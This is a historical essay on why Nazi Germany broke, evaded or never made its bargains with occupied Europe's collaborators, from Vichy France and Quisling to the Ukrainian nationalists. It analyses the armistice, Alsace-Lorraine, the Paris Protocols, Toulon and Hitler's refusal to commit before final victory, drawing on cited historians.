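# Why Nazi Germany broke its bargains with collaborators

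## German rule in occupied Europe and the people who bargained with it

By the summer of 1942 Germany ruled or dominated most of continental Europe, from the Atlantic coast of France to the Caucasus. It had too few officials and policemen to run this territory alone, so it relied on local people. Civil servants kept issuing ration cards, police kept making arrests, factories accepted German orders, and some political parties recruited volunteers for the eastern front. A collaborator, in the sense the word took on during the war, was a person, party or government in an occupied country that chose to serve German aims. Most collaborators expected a peace treaty, a state of their own, more territory, or power at home in return. Few got much of what they expected, and historians still disagree about why.

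### Forms of rule

Scholars do not agree on how many kinds of German occupation there were. Nazi theorists of administration counted three, and the German historian Karl Dietrich Bracher counted three different ones. The Polish historian Czesław Madajczyk proposed six in his comparative study of Axis occupation, *Die Besatzungssysteme der Achsenmächte*. A simpler list of five covers the places where people tried to bargain.

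Annexation left the least room for bargaining. In the autumn of 1939 Germany annexed western Poland and recognised no Polish partner there. It ran much of the rest of the country as the General Government, under a governor, Hans Frank, who reported directly to Hitler. This territory was not formally part of Germany, but EHNE's *Occupation Regimes and Logic*, an entry in a French online encyclopedia of European history, describes Frank's methods as repression aimed at reducing the population to servitude.

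Elsewhere Hitler installed a Reich commissioner, a German civilian governor answerable to him. In Norway he gave the post to Josef Terboven, a Nazi party boss from Essen, on 24 April 1940, two weeks after the invasion. According to the Norwegian Government's chronology of its wartime ministries, Terboven first negotiated with the leaders of the Norwegian parliament over a new governing council. When those talks broke down in September, he dismissed the politically neutral council that had been running civil affairs and put thirteen Norwegians of his choosing in charge of the ministries, nine of them from the country's fascist party. A Reich commissioner's rule was much harsher in Ukraine. *Direct German Rule in Ukraine*, from the Ukrainian Canadian documentation centre UCRDC, reports that the Germans divided the country between the General Government, a Reich commissioner and the army, and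 allowed no Ukrainian government at all.

Under military administration, the German army governed the territory. Belgium is the standard example. Its ministers had fled, eventually to London, and the senior civil servants they left behind ran the ministries under a German general, Alexander von Falkenhausen, who also governed a strip of northern France. Client states had their own governments and flags. Slovakia, which broke away from Czechoslovakia under German pressure in March 1939, was independent within limits that Berlin set.

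Denmark kept more self-government than any other country that German troops occupied in 1940. Its government accepted the official German explanation that the invasion of 9 April was meant to protect Denmark, and it stayed in office under German supervision. Bjerre explains in *Danish Reports* that the Danes kept control of their government, police, courts and army until August 1943, and dealt with the occupier through the two countries' foreign ministries. The government then stepped down amid popular unrest and German demands that it ban strikes and introduce the death penalty for sabotage. Madajczyk thinks that Germany only feigned respect for Danish sovereignty to impress neutral states, and could easily have ended Danish independence when the time came. He may well be right about Germany's intention, but the arrangement still gave the Danes more than three years of self-government.

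France was ruled in several ways at once. The armistice of 22 June 1940 left in place a French government, which settled in the spa town of Vichy and in principle had authority over the whole country. In practice, the German army held the north and the Atlantic coast, where French laws needed German approval, and Germany annexed Alsace and the Moselle in all but name. Aglan, Chapoutot and Guieu (2026), in *Ein Reich, zwei französische Wirklichkeiten*, identify three means of pressure that the armistice gave Germany. Germany controlled the demarcation line between the occupied and unoccupied zones, could hold 1.8 million French prisoners of war until there was a peace treaty, and could charge France for the upkeep of German troops. It first set these occupation costs at 400 million francs a day.

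These differences reflected a broader one between west and east. Roshwald, in *Occupied*, a comparative history of Axis occupation, points out that in western Europe the Germans began by co-opting national governments and administrations, as far as these would cooperate. In much of eastern Europe they tended to regard the inhabitants as racially unworthy even of the token self-rule that Germany had offered there in 1918. A Danish or French minister could therefore bargain from an existing office, backed by a police force and a tax system, while a Ukrainian nationalist first had to create his own position and hope that the Germans would recognise it.

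### The collaborators and what they wanted

Marshal Philippe Pétain, the 84-year-old hero of the First World War battle of Verdun, headed the Vichy government. He believed that Germany had won for good. He offered to keep France quiet, have French officials carry out German orders in the occupied zone, and defend the colonies against the British and Charles de Gaulle's Free French. In return he wanted the prisoners home, a more open demarcation line, lower occupation costs, better food supplies and, eventually, a mild peace. Pierre Laval, his deputy in 1940 and head of government from April 1942, hoped that Germany would treat France as an "associated power" in the peace settlement. Admiral François Darlan ran the government for most of the time between Laval's two terms. In May 1941 Darlan offered Germany the use of airfields in Syria, a supply route to its army in Africa through the Tunisian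 port of Bizerte, and a submarine base at Dakar. He wanted to replace the armistice with normal diplomatic relations.

Vidkun Quisling had much less to bargain with. He was a former Norwegian defence minister whose party, Nasjonal Samling (National Union), took 2.2 per cent of the vote in 1933, less in 1936, and never won a seat in parliament. On the day of the invasion he declared himself head of government over the radio, but the Germans forced him out six days later, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's article *Vidkun Quisling*. They brought him back as minister-president in February 1942, under Terboven. He could offer a party willing to run Norway for Germany, but he wanted to govern the country himself. At his trial in 1945 he said that he had always been working to restore Norwegian independence, but the court did not believe him.

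Anton Mussert led the Dutch National Socialist Movement (NSB), which supplied mayors, police, and volunteers for the eastern front. He wanted to lead a Dutch state that included the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium and belonged to a league of Germanic peoples (the Nazi category for Norwegians, Danes, Dutch and Flemings).

The Flemish nationalists of the Vlaams Nationaal Verbond (Flemish National League), led by Staf De Clercq and later Hendrik Elias, wanted Flanders to leave Belgium and, if possible, join the Netherlands. They also took posts in town halls and recruited soldiers. A smaller Flemish group close to the SS asked for Flanders to become part of Germany.

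In the east, the offers came when Germany attacked the Soviet Union in June 1941. Stepan Bandera's wing of the Organization of Ukrainian Nationalists had provided men for two battalions in German service, and on 30 June its members proclaimed a Ukrainian state in Lviv. The Lithuanian Activist Front rose against the retreating Soviet forces and set up a provisional government in Kaunas. Neither group had asked Germany first, but both offered it an ally against the Soviet Union and wanted it to recognise their independence.

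General Andrei Vlasov, a Soviet commander who had distinguished himself in the defence of Moscow, approached the Germans later than the other collaborators and had less to bargain with. After the Germans captured him in July 1942, he offered to raise an army from the Soviet prisoners in their camps. He wanted a Russia without Stalin that would be Germany's ally rather than its colony.

### State collaboration and fascist collaboration

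Pétain and Quisling collaborated in different ways. EHNE's article on collaboration summarises the distinction that the political scientist Stanley Hoffmann drew in 1968 between state collaboration and "collaborationism". In state collaboration, an existing government or administration works with the occupier, willingly or not, to keep public order and economic life going, which the occupier also wants. Collaborationism is the work of individuals who serve the occupier out of conviction, and in occupied Europe these were mostly members of fascist parties. Hoffmann also divided willing collaborators by motive. According to History News Network's *How History Will Judge the Complicit*, an excerpt from an essay in *The Atlantic*, some worked with the enemy in the name of the national interest, while others admired fascism or hoped that the Nazis would strengthen a country they thought corrupt.

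A government like Vichy's wanted concessions for the country: prisoners, food, territory, a treaty. A fascist party wanted the Germans to put it in power, which usually meant removing the officials who were already collaborating on the state's behalf. Several such parties competed in Paris, including those of Jacques Doriot and Marcel Déat, and each saw itself as the future single party. Hitler remarked in August 1941 that the French should keep their parties, and that the more social-revolutionary movements they had, the better for Germany. As long as the Paris fascists were available as an alternative, Vichy had to fear that the Germans would replace it.

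Berlin mostly preferred the established elites. According to EHNE, this was because it put economic, military and security needs ahead of ideology, and saw little reason to turn to extremists while experienced officials would keep order for it. Quisling's six days in office fit this explanation well, because the Germans soon found out how little support he had.

The two kinds overlapped. Many fascists thought of themselves as patriots, and respectable governments did terrible things of their own accord. Vichy began passing antisemitic laws without German orders, partly to demonstrate its sovereignty, and French officials and police later took part in the deportations. In Norway, Quisling signed the laws under which Norwegian police arrested the country's Jews, and the Germans deported 772 people. Bjerre, writing about Denmark, uses "collaboration" only for working with the Germans out of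 self-interest or conviction, and calls the Danish government's policy "cooperation". He also describes how Danish leaders gradually came to accept demands they would have refused in April 1940.

Vichy and Germany meant different things by "collaboration." Aglan and her co-authors write that Vichy wanted a collaboration for peace, while Germany wanted one only for the war.

### The German side

On the German side, only Hitler could decide the future of an occupied country. Several organizations below him dealt with collaborators, and they quarrelled for most of the war because their authority overlapped.

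| German organization | What it ran | Collaborators it dealt with |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign Office, under Joachim von Ribbentrop | Embassies and envoys in Paris, Copenhagen and the client states | Vichy, the Danish government, Slovakia |
| SS, under Heinrich Himmler | Police, resettlement, recruitment of foreign volunteers | Fascist parties in the "Germanic" countries; Vlasov from 1944 |
| Army | Belgium, occupied France, the area behind the eastern front | Belgian and French officials; Vlasov from 1942 |
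| Economic apparatus of Hermann Göring | Raw materials, industrial orders, requisitions | Firms and economic ministries |
| Ministry for the Occupied Eastern Territories, under Alfred Rosenberg | On paper, the Reich commissioners in Ukraine and the Baltic region | Baltic and Ukrainian nationalists |

Ribbentrop's representative in Paris was Otto Abetz, a young Francophile whom French visitors found sympathetic. But in a memorandum of July 1940, he proposed to keep France weak, internally divided, permanently dependent on Germany, and always afraid that Germany would occupy the rest of the country.

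Himmler's power extended well beyond policing, though Madajczyk complains that historians have too often treated him as just a police chief. In the autumn of 1939 Hitler put him in charge of "strengthening Germandom", which covered Germanizing conquered land by assimilating the inhabitants whom the SS judged racially suitable and expelling, subjugating or killing the others. In the summer of 1942 Himmler also gained the exclusive right to handle certain dealings with political organizations in Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands and Belgium. Mussert, Quisling and the Flemish nationalists therefore had to deal with a man who wanted to absorb their countries.

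Rosenberg had dealt with collaborators the longest but probably had the least power to help them. He had sponsored Quisling before the war and arranged a German stipend for Quisling's party. EBSCO's biography of Quisling notes that even then, Hitler would not commit to an official relationship.

### Turning points

What collaborators could hope for changed with the war, and four dates mattered most.

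- **June 1940.** Norway capitulated on 10 June and France signed its armistice on the 22nd. In the west, people who bargained with Germany now generally did so in the belief that the war was over or nearly so. Pétain was still calling the Germans invincible in December.
- **June 1941.** Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June. This brought in the eastern nationalists, and it gave western fascists a crusade to join. The German military command in France, in reports that were on the optimistic side, estimated that support for collaboration rose from 15 to 25 per cent of the French. But Germany also began to demand more weapons, food, workers and soldiers from its partners, and over time the old elites became less willing to help.
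- **November 1942.** Allied troops landed in French North Africa, and the German army occupied southern France in response. Vichy lost its unoccupied zone, and soon its fleet as well. In the same month the Red Army encircled a German army at Stalingrad. According to *Vor und nach Paxton*, a German article on the historian Robert Paxton, he found that most of the French had backed Pétain in 1940 and that a majority leaned towards the Resistance only from that winter. German troops later moved into allied countries too: USHMM's *German Rule in Occupied Europe* lists central and northern Italy, Slovakia and Hungary.
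- **Summer 1944.** The Allies landed in Normandy and the Red Army broke the German front in Belarus. By the autumn Germany had lost nearly all of France and Belgium, and many of the collaborators from both countries were in Germany, some as refugees and some, like Pétain, under guard. In September Himmler agreed to see Vlasov.

### Four explanations

Historians have given four main reasons why the collaborators received so little. Hitler refused to commit to any political settlement before final victory (*Endsieg*). Nazi racial plans for the occupied peoples had already ruled out what their leaders were asking for. Germany was a polycracy, a system of competing power centres under one leader, so one agency could block what another offered. And the German war economy needed so much money, food and labour from the occupied countries that Germany had little left to concede.

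## Which promises were broken and which were never made

Germany failed its collaborators in several ways, and no single explanation fits them all. In a breach, Germany violated a formal undertaking. In an unratified deal, negotiators agreed on terms that their governments never both accepted, so either side might be to blame. A vague assurance was a hint of some later reward, with no amount or date attached. And some collaborators hoped for rewards that Germany had never promised, occasionally after a German had told them to expect nothing. A full account has to explain why Germany signed treaties it later broke, and why it saw no need to bargain with collaborators whose offers it left unanswered.

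France is the best place to test these distinctions, because there was a treaty to break. In Poland, Norway, the Netherlands and Belgium the armies had surrendered while the governments went abroad and fought on. France was the first defeated country whose government signed a treaty with Germany to end the fighting. Böhme (1966), in *Deutschland und Frankreich im Zweiten Weltkrieg*, describes what happened to that treaty from the German side. He was chief of staff of the German armistice commission from June 1940 to March 1943, so he knew the negotiations well, but he was also a general writing about his own service. He usually presents the soldiers as sensible and puts most of the blame on Hitler and Ribbentrop, so his dates and treaty terms are probably more reliable than his judgments.

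### The armistice and Alsace-Lorraine

Hitler wanted France out of the war and its fleet and colonies out of British hands, so he offered terms that Pétain's government could accept. The terms left the south unoccupied and the French government in authority over the whole country. France could keep 100,000 soldiers at home for internal order, the number that the Treaty of Versailles had allowed Germany. Germany made no claim to the colonies, and it solemnly declared that it would not claim the French fleet, either during the armistice or in the peace treaty. *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State*, a cable from the American ambassador Joseph Kennedy, summarizes the naval article, including an exception for ships needed to watch the coast and sweep mines.

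In return France agreed to demobilise, to store its surplus weapons under German control, and to make its officials in the occupied zone obey the German commanders. The French ministers had decided to refuse if Germany demanded the fleet or any colony, and they were relieved when it asked for neither. The British had less faith in the German declaration. On 3 July 1940 they attacked the French ships at Mers-el-Kébir in Algeria. Aglan and colleagues put the French dead at 1,380.

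Nobody mentioned Alsace-Lorraine when France signed the armistice. Hitler had already decided to take back the region within its 1914 borders without waiting for a peace conference, but he left territorial demands out of the armistice so that Pétain would find it easier to sign. He put Alsace under Robert Wagner, the Nazi party boss of neighbouring Baden, and Lorraine under Josef Bürckel, who ran the Saar-Palatinate, and told them to absorb both into Germany. On 24 July, a month after the armistice took effect, Germany moved its customs frontier to the 1914 border. In the autumn Bürckel announced the immediate expulsion of about 100,000 French-speaking Lorrainers to the unoccupied zone. Abetz and the German army in France tried to stop him, but Hitler backed Bürckel.

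The armistice gave Germany the rights of an occupying power and left sovereignty with France, and an occupying power may not move the frontier or expel the inhabitants. Germany never proclaimed the annexation, and no clause of the armistice named the region, but these facts would have been a weak defence. Vichy protested repeatedly that Germany was violating the armistice, and Böhme agrees. But Vichy did not make its dealings with Berlin depend on the matter. It assumed that Germany had won the war, and seems to have accepted that the region had changed hands once more.

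### The occupation of the south

Germany had a plan to occupy the rest of France nearly two years before it did so. *Directive No. 19* (Hitler, 1940), issued on 10 December 1940, ordered German forces to prepare for a rapid occupation of the unoccupied zone, code-named Attila. They were to carry it out if there was any sign of revolt in the colonies under General Maxime Weygand, Vichy's delegate in Africa. They were also to seize the French home fleet, or at least keep it from joining the enemy, and to camouflage their preparations to avoid alarming the French. On the same day, in Paris, General Walter Warlimont of the German high command was discussing with Laval, Darlan and the French war minister how Vichy might win back the African territory it had lost to de Gaulle.

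Attila was a contingency plan that depended on a French defection, so it did not in itself breach the armistice. But if a general in Algiers changed sides, Hitler meant to treat the whole armistice as void, including his declaration about the fleet. On 29 May 1942, six weeks after Laval returned to office, Hitler replaced Attila with an order that set a looser condition. WW2DB's *Führer Directive 42* (1942), an online transcription of that order, refers only to developments in unoccupied France or French North Africa that might make a full occupation necessary.

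When the Allies landed in Morocco and Algeria on 8 November 1942, Hitler first offered Vichy an alliance. If France would fight Britain and the United States, he was prepared to go with it "through thick and thin". For two years he had refused to make political concessions in return for French help, but now, according to Böhme, he seemed ready to make them. Vichy evaded the question, breaking off relations with Washington but not declaring war. Darlan surrendered Algiers but refused, for the moment, a ceasefire for the rest of North Africa. Hitler dropped the offer within two days. When Laval reached Munich for talks on 10 November, the Germans were already preparing to invade the southern zone. They told him about the invasion only the next morning, when their troops had already crossed the demarcation line.

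Hitler defended the invasion in a letter to Pétain that day, published in English as *Chancellor Adolf Hitler's Letter to Marshal Petain Announcing Complete German Occupation* (1942). He argued that the Allies would land next in Corsica and southern France, that France could no longer meet its obligations, and that "the foundations of the armistice have ceased to exist". Pétain told Field Marshal Gerd von Rundstedt, the German commander in the west, that the invasion broke the armistice. Berlin regarded this protest as a formality, according to a press report of 11 November, *Petain's Protest*, in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past.

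The German argument had some basis. Darlan agreed to a ceasefire for all of North Africa on 10 November, and Pétain disowned him in public but approved in secret by coded telegram. But French forces had fought the Allies for three days and lost about 2,000 dead and wounded. Hitler does not seem to have known about the telegrams, and in Böhme's account he had decided on the invasion before Darlan's general ceasefire. Germany therefore had an arguable excuse for its breach in occupying the south, but none in Alsace-Lorraine.

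Germany's occupation of the naval port of Toulon is harder to defend. Hitler agreed to leave the port and the fleet alone after the two French admirals in command gave their word of honour to stay there, to do nothing against Germany and Italy, and to defend the base against the Allies. Sixteen days after entering the southern zone, German troops broke into the port and also disarmed what was left of the French army. In a second letter, *Chancellor Adolf Hitler's Letter to Marshal Petain Announcing Decision to Occupy Toulon* (1942), Hitler accused the admirals of ordering their men on 12 November not to fire on an Allied landing. He also dismissed claims that Germany had ever intended to seize the fleet as "complete inventions or lies", although his own directive of December 1940 contradicts this.

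Böhme calls the charge against the admirals unprovable and finds that they did not break their word, though he adds that Pétain's secret dealings with Darlan gave Hitler some reason for suspicion. The Germans never got the ships, because the French crews sank 3 battleships, 7 cruisers, 25 destroyers and 25 submarines in the harbour.

### The Paris Protocols

The Paris Protocols of May 1941 were the closest Vichy and Germany came to a real exchange. At the end of April a revolt broke out in Iraq against a government under British influence. Germany could supply the rebels only by air, and French-held Syria lay on the way. Hitler had ignored Vichy's approaches all spring but was now willing to negotiate. On 6 May Darlan agreed to let German aircraft land at a Syrian airfield and to send the rebels weapons from French stocks. Germany agreed to ease traffic across the demarcation line, cut occupation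 costs by a quarter, and release the prisoners below officer rank who had also served in the First World War.

A few days later, Hitler met Darlan and told him that Germany would give a concession in return for each valuable French one, case by case. Darlan and Warlimont then negotiated at the German embassy in Paris and signed an agreement in three parts on 27 and 28 May. One part put the help for Iraq in writing, and the other two gave the details of the offers of Bizerte and Dakar. French ships would carry supplies from Toulon to Bizerte, and the supplies would then go overland through Tunisia to the German army in Libya. Germany would use Dakar first for submarines and merchant ships, and later for surface warships and aircraft. In each part, Germany agreed to let France strengthen its forces in Africa.

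Darlan realised that all this would eventually bring France into armed conflict with Britain. He refused to sign until Abetz attached a political protocol, under which the measures in West and Equatorial Africa would begin only after Germany had made political and economic concessions. Nobody specified these concessions in writing, but they had to be large enough for Vichy to justify such a conflict to the French public.

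France kept its part of the bargain over Iraq and lost Syria as a result. British and Free French troops invaded on 8 June, and Vichy's garrison surrendered on 14 July. France did not open the supply route through Bizerte in the form agreed or hand over Dakar as a base, but later in 1941 it sold the German army in Libya guns, ammunition, vehicles, food and fuel from its North African stocks. Germany never made the political concessions.

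Vichy backed away from the agreements first. Weygand came to Vichy on 2 June and flatly refused to carry out the Tunisian and Dakar agreements while he was responsible for French Africa. Darlan wavered, then used the political protocol to stall. He gave Abetz a list of demands that amounted to asking for peace treaty terms in advance. Weygand went back to Africa reassured, certain that Germany would never accept them.

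Hitler soon had his own reason to drop the matter. After invading the Soviet Union on 22 June, he expected to defeat it quickly and then finish off Britain, so he no longer needed France. When Darlan asked on 14 July to replace the armistice with preliminary peace treaties, Abetz had to give him an evasive answer. In December, with its army retreating in Libya, Germany tried again to get the Tunisian route, and Vichy again wanted the armistice revised first.

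Böhme judged that neither side was seriously willing to commit itself, because each distrusted the other and preferred to stay free to act. This seems right, and it makes the protocols a poor example of a broken German promise. Abetz had agreed in principle that Germany would make concessions in return, Vichy demanded more than it expected Germany to accept, and Hitler declined to concede anything.

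### Assurances and hopes

German officials gave assurances more readily than written commitments. Wilhelm Keitel, who conducted the armistice talks for Germany, told the French delegates that they had to accept or reject the text as a whole. He made one written concession, which let France keep its warplanes in storage, but repeatedly assured the delegates that Germany could consider French wishes when it applied the treaty. Vichy later made many requests, including after Pétain met Hitler at Montoire in October 1940, and Germany granted very few.

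Weygand's dismissal is the clearest case of a collaborator making a concession before getting anything in return. On 12 November 1941 Pétain complained to Abetz about the harshness of the occupation, and Abetz told him that it could become milder only if Weygand went. Pétain removed Weygand six days later. On 1 December he met Göring in Burgundy with a long memorandum of French grievances and requests, and Göring refused even to take it. Abetz had no power to make the occupation milder. He had already failed to stop the expulsions from Lorraine, and that autumn he failed to stop the army from shooting hostages.

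Historians differ on whether Abetz meant what he said. Böhme portrays him as a sincere believer in Franco-German partnership who misread Hitler. Aglan and colleagues cite the historian Barbara Lambauer, who argues that Abetz's policy was to feed the illusion of a later partnership so that the west stayed quiet while Germany extracted as much as it could. The two views are partly compatible, since Abetz may have wanted France to have a place in a German Europe and also wanted the French to overestimate that place.

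Hitler also gave France assurances. In May 1941 he told Darlan that a France willing to help Germany could expect a lenient peace, and that a hostile France would be carved up. In his letter of 11 November 1942 he wrote that he would withdraw his troops behind the demarcation line as soon as the situation in the Mediterranean allowed, but German troops stayed in the south until the Allies drove them out in 1944. After Toulon he held out the prospect of a new French army, navy and air force, and of help in recovering the colonies. According to *When Petain Bowed to Hitler*, a December 1942 news report also in Papers Past, Pétain answered that he could "only bow to these decisions" and that his first duty was to rebuild an army.

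In other cases Germany had not even hinted at a reward. In April 1941 a group of younger Vichy ministers, with Darlan's approval, sent Abetz a detailed plan for France's place in the new Europe. Hitler did not reply. He had told his officials in February that relations with France were to be based only on the armistice and its strict enforcement.

Laval had even less reason to hope. In March 1942 Göring met him in Paris, told him that the conditions for Franco-German cooperation no longer existed, and advised him not to take office. Laval took office anyway, after Hitler came to favour him out of anger that Roosevelt had warned Vichy against appointing him. In May he wrote warmly to Ribbentrop, offering French workers to replace Germans at the front and asking for a constructive policy towards France in return. Ribbentrop replied that assurances were of no use to Germany and that France should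 prove its good will by its actions. According to Böhme, Laval began to lose faith in his policy in July.

Collaborators elsewhere often had weaker assurances from Germany, or none. The Ukrainian and Lithuanian nationalists who set up governments in June 1941 had no German promise of independence. Hitler already regarded the Netherlands as part of a coming Germanic empire, but he deliberately left its future status open because he was concerned about opinion in Britain and America and about the Dutch colonies in South-East Asia. He had no clear plan for Belgium and kept the military administration there because it ruled nothing out. Mussert and the Flemish nationalists could see this silence as an opportunity.

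### Whose idea was collaboration?

Where Germany had made no promise, collaborators may have proposed the bargain themselves. The American historian Robert Paxton argued this about France in *Vichy France* (1972). *Vor und nach Paxton* quotes his best-known sentence, "collaboration was a French proposal that Hitler ultimately rejected". Paxton held that the Vichy government had room to act and used it, contrary to the view that it simply obeyed Germany. It wanted a good place for France in a Europe that it expected Germany to dominate. It also wanted to remake France as an authoritarian and hierarchical society through its "National Revolution", which depended on German tolerance.

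Paxton had forerunners, including the German historian Eberhard Jäckel, who published *Frankreich in Hitlers Europa*, a study of German policy towards France, in 1966. Aglan and colleagues draw on Jäckel and Lambauer for the view that Hitler's interest was in getting France to declare war on Britain and the United States. This view fits November 1942 well, but it fits less well with the summer of 1941, when Hitler refused to let France restore its military reputation on the eastern front and the French volunteers there amounted to a single regiment.

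Much of the German evidence supports Paxton. Darlan courted Berlin for three months in early 1941, and Laval did the same in 1942. Hitler told Pétain in the Toulon letter that he had never asked a member of the French government to come to him, and that every meeting had been at French request. This was nearly true, though Hitler had summoned Laval to Munich less than three weeks earlier.

But the thesis needs qualifying. Germany made the approach in May 1941 and again in November 1942, both times because it needed something in the Mediterranean or the Middle East. Paxton also rejected the claim that Pétain had played a double game, but Pétain's coded telegrams to Darlan were at least one instance of it. *Vor und nach Paxton* makes the most important criticism here, that Paxton lost sight of how much pressure the Germans really applied. More recent historians, such as Philippe Burrin, examine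 the occupation authorities and Vichy together. When Pétain dismissed Laval in December 1940, Abetz arrived in Vichy with an escort of armoured cars and demanded that Pétain take him back. Pétain managed to refuse, which supports Paxton's point about room to act, but a government under such pressure was hardly making proposals freely.

The 2026 history by Aglan and colleagues puts less weight on who proposed collaboration and more on how the two sides' aims differed, with Vichy collaborating for peace and Germany for war. Pétain believed that he could negotiate as an equal and so remove the distinction between victor and vanquished. In an October 1940 speech he described a new kind of peace based on cooperation, but conceded that the choice lay first with the victor. Hitler saw France as a vassal and a supplier to the German war economy. On this reading, both governments could talk of "collaboration"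 for years, and even sign agreements, without ever agreeing on what France would get for its help.

The table sets out the main cases. Denmark appears for contrast, because there Germany largely kept to its undertaking for three years.

| Case | What was said | By whom, and with what authority | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Breach:** Alsace-Lorraine, 1940 | France keeps authority over its whole territory | Keitel, in a signed treaty on Hitler's terms | Germany moved the customs frontier within a month and ruled the region as its own |
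| **Breach:** southern France, 1942 | Germany occupies only the north and the Atlantic coast | The same treaty | German and Italian troops occupied the south on 11 November 1942 |
| **Breach:** Toulon, 1942 | Germany leaves the port and fleet alone | Hitler, in exchange for two admirals' word of honour | German troops broke in on 27 November, and the French sank the fleet |
| **Unratified deal:** Paris Protocols, 1941 | French bases and supply routes in return for military and political concessions | Darlan and Warlimont, with a political protocol from Abetz | France helped in Syria but withheld the rest, and Hitler refused political concessions |
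| **Vague assurance:** a lenient peace, 1941 | France will fare better if it helps Germany | Hitler, in conversation with Darlan | No peace treaty |
| **Vague assurance:** Weygand, 1941 | The occupation can become milder if he goes | Abetz, who did not control occupation policy | Pétain dismissed Weygand, and Göring refused to take the French requests |
| **Vague assurance:** withdrawal from the south, 1942 | German troops will leave when the Mediterranean is safe | Hitler, by letter | They stayed until the Allies drove them out |
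| **Own hope:** Laval, 1942 | France will earn a worthy place in Europe | Laval himself, after a warning from Göring | Ribbentrop asked for deeds, and German demands grew |
| **Own hope:** Quisling, 1940–42 | He will govern Norway | Quisling himself; before the war Hitler had avoided any official tie | He became minister-president under Terboven, and Hitler postponed a peace |
| **Own hope:** Ukraine and Lithuania, 1941 | Independent states allied to Germany | Local nationalists, without German consent | Germany recognised neither |
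| **Largely kept until 1943:** Denmark, 1940 | Germany will respect Danish independence | The German government, through its envoy | The Danes kept their own government until August 1943 |

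## Hitler's refusal to commit himself before final victory

Darlan, Laval and Quisling asked Germany for different things and got much the same reply, which was that the matter would have to wait. One explanation for the failed bargains takes that reply more or less at face value. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Any settlement that Germany made during the war would limit what it could do after winning.
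2. Waiting cost Germany little, because the collaborators kept serving it anyway.
3. So Hitler postponed every settlement until final victory.

A cautious victor with eager partners might also have refused to commit himself before final victory, so Hitler's refusal need not mean that he was unusually dishonest or despised the people he dealt with.

In 1940, Hitler seems to have worried less about having to keep a promise than about the damage it could do as soon as a third party heard of it. A promise would not have limited him, because he was willing to break his word, as he did when he took Alsace-Lorraine within weeks of signing the armistice.

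### The minutes of 16 July 1941

On 16 July 1941, three and a half weeks after the invasion of the Soviet Union, Hitler openly explained why he preferred silence. He called Göring, Rosenberg, Keitel and two senior officials to his headquarters to discuss how Germany would rule the east. One of the officials, Martin Bormann, who ran the Nazi party's central office, took notes. *Martin Bormann’s Minutes of a Meeting at Hitler’s Headquarters (July 16, 1941)* later became an exhibit at the Nuremberg trial. It is a summary rather than a transcript, so some of the phrasing may be Bormann's own, but he had no obvious reason to make Hitler sound more devious than he was.

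Hitler began by complaining that a Vichy newspaper had called the war against the Soviet Union Europe's war. He took this as a hint that other European states should share in the gains. Darlan had asked for preliminary peace treaties only two days earlier, though Bormann's notes do not mention his request. Hitler said that Germany should know its own aims but did not need to announce them. Declarations were superfluous, he said, because "wherever our power extends, we can do everything", and beyond that Germany could do nothing anyway.

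This argument overlooks what Germany could get only if others chose to provide it, such as the use of a French port in Africa or Spain's entry into the war. Germany could seize a Ukrainian harvest whatever it had told the Ukrainians, and no declaration would have helped it seize one in Canada. But a promise could make a difference when Germany needed French or Spanish cooperation. Hitler knew this, since he had spent much of October 1940 on that problem.

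He also had a tactical reason for keeping quiet. He did not want to turn any people into enemies "prematurely and unnecessarily", so he told the meeting that "we shall act as though we wanted to exercise a mandate only". After the First World War the League of Nations had given other powers mandates over former German and Ottoman territories, which they were supposed to run for the good of the inhabitants. Germany would similarly call itself a liberator, and claim that the war had obliged it to occupy an area and that it was providing order, food and transport in the inhabitants' interest.

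Behind this facade, Germany would prepare what Hitler called the "definitive regime" in secret and do nothing that might get in its way. It would shoot and resettle people as it saw fit. Hitler had already decided much of the regime's form. Germans would settle the Crimea after everyone else had left, and Galicia, the Baltic lands and the German-settled region on the Volga would become part of the Reich. "We shall never withdraw from these areas", he said. He even wanted to annex Finland, which was fighting on Germany's side, as a federated state.

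Two of his other instructions left little room for a local partner. The first was that Germany should never base its position on particular individuals, and should learn from how the British dealt with the Indian princes, because the regime had to rest on soldiers. The second was that only Germans should carry arms. Hitler said that enlisting subject peoples might seem easier at first, but Germany would certainly regret it. Leaders like Bandera and Vlasov were offering themselves and their armed followers, and Hitler did not want to depend on either. He was almost as wary of established allies. He told the meeting that relations with Romania were good, but nobody could know how long that would last, so Germany should draw its frontiers without relying on Romanian goodwill.

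The most important passage for western collaborators is Hitler's statement that Germany should proceed exactly as it had in Norway, Denmark, Holland and Belgium, where it had also said nothing about its aims. He was describing the silence that Quisling and Mussert had met with as a deliberate method that had worked. But he did not say what the aims in those four countries were, or whether he had settled them by 1940. He was not quite right about Denmark, since Germany had promised to respect its independence. He left France off the list, perhaps because he had signed a treaty with its government.

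### Montoire and the claims on French Africa

By the autumn of 1940 Hitler had failed to bring Britain to terms and had given up on an early landing there. His commanders looked to the Mediterranean. Germany could take Gibraltar and close the western entrance to the sea if Spain entered the war, and Britain could not use France's African colonies as bases as long as France held them. France's hold looked uncertain at the end of August, when most of French Equatorial Africa went over to de Gaulle, but firmer a month later, after the Vichy garrison at Dakar beat off a British and Free French attack.

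Germany wanted Spain to join the war, France to keep defending its colonies, and Italy to stay content, but all three wanted the same African territory.

| Country | What it wanted | What Hitler told it in 1940 |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Nice, Corsica, Tunisia, part of eastern Algeria, French Somaliland | He would support these claims in the peace treaty |
| Spain | Gibraltar, French Morocco, the Oran region of Algeria, more land around its own colonies further south | He was ready to recognise the claim to Morocco, if Germany got a share of the raw materials |
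| France | To keep its empire | Its peace terms would depend on how the war ended |
| Germany | Colonies in central Africa for raw materials, and bases on or near the Moroccan coast | |

Hitler made the promise to Italy first, when he met Mussolini in Munich on 18 June 1940, before the armistice with France. Böhme explains that Hitler regarded the Mediterranean as purely Italy's concern, so the promise gave away nothing he wanted for Germany. But Hitler also told Mussolini that he had no wish to destroy the British Empire. *The Russo-German Alliance* (Rossi, 1949), a history that the former Italian communist Angelo Tasca wrote under a pen name, concludes from this that Hitler hoped to make peace on the basis of what he had already won. Satisfying Mussolini and Franco would have meant fighting on until they could share out French and British Africa. If Rossi is right, generous colonial promises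 would have made it harder for Hitler to get the peace he wanted with Britain that summer.

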